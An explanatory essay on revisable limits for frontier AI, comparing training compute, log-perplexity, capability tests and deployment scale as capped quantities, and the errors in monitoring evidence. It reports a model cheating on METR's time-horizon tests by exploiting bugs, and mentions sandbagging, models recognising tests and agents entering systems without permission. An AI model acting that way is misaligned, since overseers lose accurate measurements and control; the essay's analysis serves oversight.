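# Revising limits on frontier AI training and deployment as monitoring evidence arrives

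## What a revisable cap is and how the review loop works

A revisable cap on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on building or running AI models that comes with a procedure for changing it. It may limit the computing power used to train a model, how capable the model may become, or how widely its developer may run it. These caps mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which a few companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build. A government can impose a cap by law, and a company can adopt one for itself. Both kinds go out of date, often within a year or two. The main difficulty is deciding when to change a cap, because the evidence arrives late, contains errors, and depends partly on what the cap allowed developers to do.

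### Training, inference and deployment scale

Developers describe the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. They usually count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that comes up again below, so developers run tens of thousands of chips in parallel.

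In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text and code. Developers then adapt the model with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. In a post on its own pretraining, OpenAI treats the first phase as the source of a model's latent abilities and the later work as a way of drawing them out, but grants that progress in algorithms can blur the boundary.

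Anyone counting operations has to decide which stages of training to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, excluding one small robotics model. Under the European Union's AI Act, the count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The 1% figure dates from mid-2024, before developers began to release reasoning models trained with long runs of reinforcement learning, so a regulator should not rely on it now.

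Running the finished model on a request is called inference. One request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the total for a model with many users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. Deployment scale means how much a model runs, measured by the number of users, tasks, tokens or simultaneous agents (copies of the model that work through long tasks with software tools). It includes use inside the company. A developer may have thousands of agents working on its own code before any customer sees the model, and a count of customers would miss them. Dean and Larsen (2026) therefore propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log internal and external inference separately.

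### A cap and a reporting threshold

A cap is a level that developers may not exceed while it is in force. A reporting threshold is a level above which developers may continue but take on duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model. The same number can serve as both, as 10²⁵ operations does.

The AI Act, which is law, sets a reporting threshold. As Heim and Koessler describe the 2024 text, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The company may still train the model and then train a larger one. It may also try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose the risk that the Act presumes above the threshold.

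The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would turn the same level into a cap. According to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune systems at or above 10²⁵ operations, except to remove dangerous capabilities or disable the system, and could not release advanced models that were still unreleased. The pause would last at least until a new federal department had its full staff. The bill provides for yearly adjustment of the level, so this would be a revisable cap, though a temporary one. (A permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in most areas of thought, stands beside it in the same bill.)

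A cap needs a more accurate measure than a reporting threshold does. Heim and Koessler favour compute as a first filter but generally oppose using it to decide what a developer must finally do about a risk, because compute is only loosely tied to danger. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, the error with what the model can do, and that with the danger, but none of these correlations is tight. Such a crude measure therefore suits a light duty. If a reporting threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some weeks to testing and paperwork, whereas a cap at the same level would stop the model altogether. Some proposals combine the two, imposing duties from one level and banning development and deployment beyond a higher one. According to the law-journal article, proposals of this kind have made exceptions to the upper limit for work at a multinational safety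 consortium and for models with strong evidence of safety.

### The loop, with an invented case

Revising a cap is a repeating cycle of five steps: measure, estimate the risk, decide, apply the new cap, and observe what follows. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the steps fit together.

Suppose a regulator allows a developer to run at most 10,000 simultaneous agents, including internal ones, and reviews that limit every quarter. The regulator has announced that it will tolerate up to 15 serious incidents a quarter, where an incident means an agent getting into a system it has no permission to use. From January to March, the developer runs all 10,000 agents, and its monitoring detects 6 incidents. These counts are the indicators, the measurements on which the regulator will base its decision.

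The monitoring caught six incidents but may have missed others. To measure how many it misses, the regulator's staff had planted mock incidents among the agents' records, and the monitoring caught 60% of them. The best estimate of the true number is therefore 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10, or one incident per thousand agents. If incidents rise in proportion to the number of agents, 15,000 agents would produce the tolerated 15. Both steps of this estimate could be wrong, because real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones and agents in larger numbers may behave differently.

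The regulator then applies its revision rule, the stated procedure for turning indicators into a new cap. Here the rule sets the target at 12 incidents, 80% of the tolerated level, so the cap rises to 12,000 agents. This leaves a buffer of 3,000 agents below the estimated tolerable level of 15,000 to allow for error.

The review takes up April, the developer and the regulator's inspectors need May to prepare, and the new cap takes effect on 1 June. By then the evidence behind it is between two and five months old. This delay is part of the lag, which is the time between a change in the world and the resulting change in the cap. The developer may have switched its agents to a new model during that time. The July review will not help much, because it will have only one month of data under the new cap.

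From July to September, the first full quarter at 12,000 agents, the monitoring catches 9 incidents. If it still detects 60% of incidents, the true number is 15, which exceeds the 12 the regulator expected and uses up the buffer. But if the monitoring has improved and now catches 75%, the true number is 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12, as predicted. The difference could also be chance, because the regulator expected about 7 catches and 9 is not unusual when the average is 7. The sensible next step is to return to measurement and repeat the test with planted incidents before changing the cap. No one yet knows how 20,000 agents would behave, because the cap has kept anyone from running that many.

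### Two ways of setting it wrong

A cap that is too loose permits harm, while one that is too tight forgoes benefits and may also shift business to less careful developers. In the invented case, suppose the developer could have run 30,000 agents without any more incidents. Then either the work of 18,000 agents goes undone, or customers take it to a rival with worse monitoring and no cap. The rival's incidents would also be a reason against the cap, although no regulator would find them in the records of the developer it supervises. The harm from a tight cap therefore depends heavily on whether the cap also binds rivals.

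Amodei (2026) warns of both errors in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that not building AI gives up its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, and a tight cap would cost his company money, so his claim about the harm of holding back needs support from elsewhere. OpenAI reports that its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost", but it gives no figure and has the same financial interest.

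People who argue over such limits often agree that a limit can be too strict or too loose, but disagree about which error is worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable and asks for a slower pace. Sanders, quoted in Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, compares the situation to a race towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Years of excessive caution are a small loss if the harm could be irreversible, but a halt in one country mostly changes who gets there first if other states would carry on regardless. The two positions rest on different guesses about how severe the harm would be and how rivals would behave, and incident counts from a single developer will not show which guesses are right.

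The errors also differ in how easily a reviewer can see them. An agent that breaks into a system sometimes leaves a trace. But incident records don't include a medicine that nobody developed because the agents were not running, or a catastrophe that has not happened yet. A regulator who looks only at recorded incidents can therefore set a cap that is too strict or too loose.

### Why a fixed number drifts

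Even a cap that is right when it is set will become too loose as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, there would be four doublings in three years, and a developer who stayed at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could then train a model as good as one that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The cap would have become sixteen times looser without anyone revising it. (Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency since a base date.) Improvements made after pretraining also loosen the cap. Heim and Koessler report that they can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

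Other changes make the same cap too tight. Researchers may establish that models of a certain size pose little danger, or network defenders may learn to cope with them, and the cap then forbids something harmless. Cheaper hardware makes no individual model more dangerous, but it lets smaller companies and universities train models that reach the cap. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million in 2024, and cite a finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years on machine-learning chips, which would bring the price down to about $3.5 million by 2026. The number of models above a fixed level can grow very fast, from two above 10²³ FLOP in 2017 to more than 200 by the time the law-journal article appeared.

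These pressures do not cancel out predictably. Heim and Koessler, writing about reporting thresholds, conclude that it is not obvious which way a threshold should move over time. The same is true of a cap, where a move in the wrong direction has worse consequences. Limits on deployment have the same problem. Ten thousand agents do far more work in a day once a faster model runs them, but they may do less damage once monitoring can stop an incident partway through.

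### The position in December 2026

Laws use compute mainly as a reporting threshold. Europe's AI Act does this, as did Executive Order 14110 in the United States, which set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in 2023 and was later revoked by President Trump. Developers have also held back some work voluntarily. Besides OpenAI's pause in September, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Moving limits are still only proposals. OpenAI wants "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may surpass people but has not quantified them, Amodei includes speed limits in an outline for legislation, and the blog version of Larsen and Dean's (2026) proposal uses a 15% cap on the share of a company's compute that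 goes to capabilities research.

None of the works named above reports a binding cap on training compute in force in any country, but they deal chiefly with the United States and the European Union, so one could exist elsewhere. The closest thing to such a cap is the Sanders and Casar bill, which was still in committee at the last report. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

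## Choosing the quantity to limit

Most AI laws that set a numerical threshold base it on training compute. A cap could also apply to a company's total compute for capability research, log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting the next token), scores on capability tests, or deployment scale. The choice should depend on whether developers can know the figure before a training run begins, whether it means the same thing at every company, whether outsiders can check it, how easily developers can get around the limit, and how closely the figure tracks risk. No candidate does well on all of these criteria, and the figures that are easy to obtain early tend to be the least closely related to risk.

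### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate it before the run from the model's design and the amount of training data, and will usually do so carefully anyway because frontier runs are expensive. A regulator can then require precautions, such as protection against model theft, from the first day of training. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. The figure is also roughly comparable between developers, although in 2024 the field had no standard way of counting it.

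With the same algorithms, a developer that trains with less compute gets a less capable model, whereas it might lower its score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) without giving up much. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about ten times as much as one of 10²⁵, so a high compute limit does not affect start-ups and universities.

Training compute is only loosely linked to risk. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some skills appear suddenly while prediction error falls smoothly. The danger from a given skill also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how good the defences are. A compute cap designed for general-purpose models would also miss specialised models such as AI tools for biology, which generally need about a hundred times less compute. Executive Order 14110 had a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models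 trained mainly on biological sequence data.

For these reasons, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, except where the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. A cap at the frontier could qualify for that exception, but it would still stop some harmless models, and the companies could fairly object to that.

### Reinforcement learning and inference outside the count

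Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objected that compute thresholds are based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new capability. He pointed to reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs, and to reasoning models, which do better by working longer on each request. He thought regulators would have to stretch the AI Act's wording on cumulative training compute quite far to cover what makes these models capable. The pretraining slowdown did not last, at least at OpenAI, whose measurements improved steeply in 2026. But his objection to compute thresholds still holds, because much of the progress in the years before had come from sources other than larger pretraining runs.

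A regulator can close part of this gap by counting the operations used for reinforcement learning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that the United States include fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler also left fine-tuning out because the known scaling laws, which relate compute to prediction error, cover only pretraining. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used for pretraining, and a plain sum of the two hides the difference. That is a reason to treat the total with caution, but it hardly justifies leaving out a stage of training that has become a major source of capability.

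Inference is harder to include because most of it happens after training has ended. A developer can have a model write a thousand attempts at a problem and pick the best, or let it reason at length before it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute this can replace, citing a 2023 study that Villalobos wrote with David Atkinson for the research group Epoch AI. By using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request than usual, a developer can get the same performance with about a hundredth of the training compute. The gains mostly level off beyond that point, except in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

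Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. If the developer balanced the model's size and its data efficiently, the usual inference compute for such a model is around 10¹¹ operations. Raising this to 10¹⁴, a thousandfold increase, would make it perform roughly like a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, which is ten times above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would have regulators add this equivalent to the training count. (Their own example raises inference to 10¹⁵ and calls the increase three orders of magnitude, but it is four.)

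The exchange rate is only a rough guide. Pistillo and Villalobos say that such estimates come from experiments with other purposes, and the 2023 study predates models trained to reason at length, which may get more out of extra inference. A company can also hardly afford to serve millions of customers at a thousand times the usual compute per request, so the loophole is less attractive for ordinary products. Cost matters less for a few very valuable requests, such as work on the design of the company's next model.

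Developers can also save training compute by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at up to about tenfold. Under a cap, the larger model would also have to be legal, but it might predate the cap or belong to a company the cap doesn't cover.

### A company's total compute for research

A limit on everything a company spends on making its models more capable would close some of these gaps. It would cover pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and the many experiments that never lead to a product. Dean and Larsen's proposed 15% cap on capability research is one such limit. The company can know in advance how much it will spend, because the limit applies to a budget.

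A share of a company's compute is a poor basis for comparing companies. Fifteen percent of a very large company's chips may be more than a smaller rival owns, and a company that doubles its chips doubles its allowance. A limit on the absolute number of operations would be the same for every company, though it would constrain only the largest.

An outsider can check a company's total computation far more easily than how the company divides it between training and other uses. Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for data centres as well as models, and Caputo gives the data-centre threshold as a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a data centre of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, so an inspector who knows which chips it has and how long they ran can calculate an upper bound on the total. But the same chips also serve customers. Reinforcement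 learning needs a great deal of inference to produce the model's attempts, and a company could record some of this inference as ordinary use. To detect that, the inspector would need logs from inside the company.

Total research compute is more closely related to how fast a company advances than to how dangerous any one of its models is. A company could stay within its limit every quarter and still develop a dangerous model, perhaps a year later than it would have without the limit. That delay may be enough if the aim is to gain time. Heim and Koessler do not include this quantity in their ranking of possible measures, and there is much less evidence about it than about training compute.

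### Log-perplexity

In a November 2026 post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until monitoring improves. He also disclosed years of internal figures. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) dates the post to 22 November.

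To measure log-perplexity, a developer takes text that the model has not seen in training and records, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is minus the mean logarithm of these probabilities:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one. Suppose the line of code "return total;" consists of three tokens, "return", " total" and ";", to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30, so the log-perplexity is 2.30 ÷ 3, or about 0.77. A better model that gave " total" a probability of 0.5 would score 0.54, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. In the first case it is about 2.2, so the model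 was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki puts GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. He says the company's models became transformative in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems one after another. He expects similarly important capabilities between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% at 0.76, and would be about 50% between 0.68 and 0.7.

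All of these figures come from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki chose the internal codebase because it is the test his company relies on most. He concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot. A fixed test makes OpenAI's models comparable with each other over time, provided the company has measured them the same way.

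Limiting log-perplexity has an advantage over limiting compute. If researchers find a better algorithm, the same compute produces a lower log-perplexity, so the limit would automatically reduce the permitted compute. A staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made this point in a personal capacity, according to the newsletter thezvi, and considered perplexity a much better basis than compute alone. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it a natural quantity to track and limit. Pachocki adds that benchmarks become less useful as models improve, since GPT-4 had largely mastered those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while perplexity has remained informative.

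Deciding where to set a limit is harder. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which capabilities would appear at which score, so the history offers no way to calculate that 0.70 is acceptable and 0.68 is not. A cap at 0.70 may be a sensible precaution against entering an unknown region, but it would not be based on an estimate of risk.

### Where log-perplexity falls short

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. The first is that scores are hard to compare across laboratories, because developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, which directly affect the score. In the example above, a tokenizer that treats " total;" as one token would split the line into only two tokens. If the model gave the whole line the same probability as before, its log-perplexity would be 2.30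 ÷ 2, or 1.15, even though it predicted the line equally well.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models on a standard collection of English text and found that tokenizers changed perplexity by up to 21.6%. An increase that large would add about 0.2 to log-perplexity, more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. The 21.6% figure is the largest effect in the study and comes from other models and another kind of text, so it can't be used to predict how much OpenAI's figures would shift at another company. But the study does show that a shared cap at two decimal places would be meaningless without a shared method of measurement.

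Microsoft has already made one valid comparison by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft places near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total error by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on how many tokens the text is split into. The example line is 13 bytes long, and both ways of splitting it give about 0.26 bits per byte. Bits per byte would not solve the problem of the test set, because other companies would presumably object to a limit based on a rival's private code, which that rival's models may predict unusually well.

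The second weakness on Pachocki's list is that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, goes further and argues that the score cannot be used to predict what an agent will do once it has access to other systems. He would test how well models complete tasks and whether they respect limits on their access. Google DeepMind researchers have also noted that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. Thezvi accepts that the mathematical results coincided with a low score but doubts how much this shows, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. With only a few models from one company, it is difficult to tell whether the results are related to perplexity specifically or to the models' general improvement.

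Gains after pretraining are a more serious problem for a cap. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. Thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. A cap slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of that progress.

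Pachocki's last concern is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. It is above zero because some of the text is unpredictable even in principle. If this floor were 0.50, to use invented numbers, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 23% of the removable error. If the floor were 0.65, the same improvement would remove 55%. Equal improvements in score may therefore reflect very different gains in capability, and a regulator who lowers a cap by 0.02 at a time could be permitting larger and larger advances.

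The published curve may also be unreliable. Thezvi mentions that the tokenizer may have changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

A developer can forecast log-perplexity only roughly before a run, but it can measure the score during the run and stop at the limit. To check the score, an outsider would need access to the base model (the model as it is after pretraining) and a test text that the developer has never seen. Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would verify its conditions, according to IBTimes Australia, which cites a Reuters report. Heim and Koessler rate prediction error as hard to manipulate, which seems too optimistic for a cap on a single kind of text, because a developer would then benefit from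 a worse score. It could leave most code out of pretraining, stay within a cap measured on code, and teach the model to program afterwards.

Effective compute, which adjusts training compute to account for better algorithms, has some of the same difficulties. Calculating it requires choosing a measure of performance, and the result is only as good as that choice. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered it promising for use inside companies but advised regulators not to rely on it yet.

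### Scores on capability tests

Capability tests measure dangerous abilities more directly than prediction error does. A regulator worried about hacking, for example, can test whether a model can break into a computer. Testers use either benchmarks, which allow comparison between models, or red-teaming, in which experts search for a particular dangerous ability or behaviour. Red-teaming examines a model in more depth but is less standardised, so two companies may get different results for similar models.

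The main weakness of test scores is that a low score is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out, since small changes in a question's wording can change the result a great deal. Heim and Koessler also warn that developers can choose favourable tests or design models that do badly on a test while keeping the underlying skill. A capable model might also hold back without being designed to. Capping scores makes these problems worse because it rewards low scores.

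A developer can test a model only once it is at least partly trained, and forecasts of test results are unreliable. A cap on capability can stop further training or prevent release, but the developer may already hold a model above the limit that someone could steal. Test scores also have no natural unit. They usually rank models correctly, but a ten-point gain at one end of the scale can mean a much greater improvement than at the other, and a nearly solved test no longer distinguishes between strong models.

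Thezvi reports that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but has not named a measure on which to base a limit. Some of the tests that O'Shei asks for, such as whether an agent respects the limits on its access, would not suit a capability cap because they measure how a model behaves, which may improve while its capability stays the same.

### Deployment scale

Heim and Koessler discuss deployment mainly in terms of the number of users. More users mean more accidents and a greater chance that a user intends harm. The number of users has little effect on the risk that the model is stolen or pursues goals its developer did not intend. Some laws already use the number of users as a reporting threshold, though not as a cap. The European Union's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the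 AI Act presumes that a model has a large market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users there.

Developers cannot know before release how many users a model will attract, so the number of users is a weak basis for an early filter. This uncertainty is less of a problem for a cap, because the developer controls access and can stop adding users or agents at the limit. The cap is also easy to tighten later. A company can switch off a third of its agents in an afternoon, but it cannot undo a training run, and deleting the model does not help if somebody has already copied it. Developers do not have this control over models whose weights (the numerical values that make up the model) anyone can download.

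A cap on users would miss internal agents and a thousandfold increase in inference per request for the same customers. A cap on all inference operations, inside and outside the company, would catch both. Operations are also easier to compare between developers than agents are, since one company's agent may do in an hour what another's does in a day. But as models become more efficient, they do more work with the same number of operations, so this limit also loosens over time.

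### Why one cap is rarely enough

A developer under a cap will look for capability or revenue wherever the cap does not apply. If pretraining compute is limited, longer reinforcement learning and more inference become more attractive. A cap on log-perplexity has a similar effect, since neither reinforcement learning nor inference improves that measure. A limit on customers encourages the developer to use the model inside the company. This can happen without bad faith, because an engineer who cannot have a larger model will try to get more out of the existing one.

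A second limit helps if it covers the way developers would get around the first. Training compute and log-perplexity are a weak pair because both leave out the capability added at inference. Pairing training compute with deployment scale is better. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, and with the number of users to catch the most widely used.

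The regulator also has to decide whether a developer must stop when it reaches either limit or only when it reaches both. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of two measures wrongly stops 10% of harmless models and misses 20% of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent. If either measure is enough to stop a model, the pair wrongly stops 19% of harmless models and misses 4% of dangerous ones. If a halt requires both, the pair wrongly stops only 1% but misses 36%. Real errors are rarely independent. For example, an algorithm that is better than expected can make training compute misleading and also make forecasts of log-perplexity from past runs inaccurate, so the second measure adds little. Requiring both makes sense when mistaken halts are the greater worry, but it lets a developer avoid a halt by staying under either limit.

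Each additional limit requires more measurement and causes more disputes. A single cap may be enough for a pause of a few months, when developers have little time to shift their effort. For a limit meant to last years, the best combination on present evidence is probably a training compute threshold, capability tests, and a cap on total inference compute. The threshold would count reinforcement learning and determine before a run which developers the rules cover. The tests would take place before wider use, and the inference cap would include internal use. Until developers agree on a common text and unit, log-perplexity can serve as an early warning only within one company, where the figures are comparable.

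The ratings below start from Heim and Koessler's 2024 first-pass ranking. The row on total research compute and the remarks on evasion under a cap follow from the arguments above.

| Quantity | Known before the run? | Comparable across developers? | Can an outsider verify it? | How can a developer evade it? | Link to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute per model | Yes, closely | Yes, if all count the same stages | Yes, from chip and cloud records | More inference; distillation | Medium |
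| Total research compute | Yes, as a budget | In operations, not as a share | The total, yes; its division only from internal logs | Booking research as ordinary use | Low to medium; mainly the pace of progress |
| Log-perplexity | Rough forecast; measurable during the run | Only with the same text and unit | With access to the base model and an unseen text | Gains after pretraining; leaving out the tested material | Medium to high for pretraining; misses later gains |
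| Capability test scores | No | With the same tests and set-up | With access to the model and expert testers | Deliberately low scores; choice of tests | Medium to high |
| Deployment scale | No, but the developer can hold to a set level | Better in operations than in users or agents | Partly; internal use needs logs | Internal use or more inference per user, if the cap counts users | High for accidents and some misuse; low for theft and unintended goals |

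## What monitoring can show, and how far it can be wrong

Whatever quantity a regulator limits, the figure comes from a record that someone made, often an employee of the regulated company. That record can be wrong in several ways. Random error occurs because small counts vary by chance from one quarter to the next. Bias shifts every reading in the same direction, as when a monitor regularly misses part of what happens. Some data may be missing, and people may change the definition of what they count. Collecting more data reduces random error but not the other problems.

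The invented case of the developer with 10,000 agents shows how large the error can be. The best estimate there was 10 incidents a quarter, based on 6 catches and a detection rate of 60%. But six is such a small count that, if incidents happen independently, it is compatible at the 95% confidence level with any long-run average from 2.2 to 13.1 catches a quarter. Dividing by 0.6 gives between about 4 and 22 incidents a quarter, a range that includes the 15 the regulator tolerates. The detection rate is uncertain as well. If the regulator's staff planted 50 mock incidents and the monitoring caught 30, the long-run detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 73%, which by itself would spread the estimate from 8 to 13.

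Real evidence about frontier models comes mainly from five sources.

| Source | What it records | Who records it | How late it arrives | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and training reports | Operations, training dates, prediction error | The developer; cloud companies for rented chips | Two weeks for an AI Act notice; months or years for voluntary disclosure | Missing data on unreleased models |
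| Capability tests | Success on a fixed set of tasks | The developer and outside testers | Usually around release | Changed definitions of success; bias if the model recognises the test |
| Tests of safeguards | The share of attacks or planted incidents that the safeguards catch | The developer, government institutes, outside testers | Weeks to months | Bias, because testers try only what they think of |
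| Incident reports | Harm or rule-breaking that somebody noticed | The developer, victims, investigators | Weeks to months | Missing data |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal data, interviews, their own experiments | Outside staff working in the company | A week to several months after the work ends | Missing data, through limits on access and redactions |

### Compute and training reports

A count of operations has little random error because it comes from the developer's own logs. The gaps are in which models the reports cover. OpenAI says the risk assessments in its governance framework for complying with the European AI Act and California's frontier model law apply to released models. In some cases they also apply to internal models, for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

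Estimates of AI progress can change considerably when they include unreleased models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied internal data at Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before. Its report described three unreleased models that finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public learned of them on 5 November, up to four months after their training finished.

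Including newer models raised the estimated acceleration. Anthropic put it at 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR estimated 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall judgement allows for anything from 1.3 to 3. METR also warned of two possible biases. The benchmark index behind the figure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

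Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal polls on the company's chat system, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. But METR also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

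Voluntary disclosure can take years. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures go back to GPT-3.5, but the company published them only in November 2026. Thezvi has called on Anthropic to release its own but thinks securities law may prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's stock-market listing ends. A regulator who wants such figures every quarter would have to require them.

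### Capability tests and the reading of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes, and fits a curve to the results:

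P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which that chance is one half, and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026 METR applied this method to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result with them left out and with them counted as successes. The last column below applies an invented cap of 40 hours, about one working week.

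| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Under a 40-hour cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Well below the cap, though the interval just reaches it |
| Left out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above the cap, but the interval includes values far below it |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None published | Far above the cap |

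METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement of what the model can do. Under this cap, the developer could release the model if the regulator used METR's standard method, but not if it used either of the others. Under a 10-hour cap, all three estimates would be over the limit, although the lowest interval extends down to 5 hours.

The choice of scoring affects this estimate more than chance does. The top of the interval around 11.3 hours is eight times the bottom, while changing the scoring moves the estimate from 11.3 to 270 hours, a factor of about 24. Each way of scoring also has a defect. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success can greatly overstate that ability, because finding a hole in a test does not show that a model could do weeks of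 engineering. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR believes that cheating also varies with the prompts and the wording of the instructions, so two testers could get different horizons from the same model without either making a mistake.

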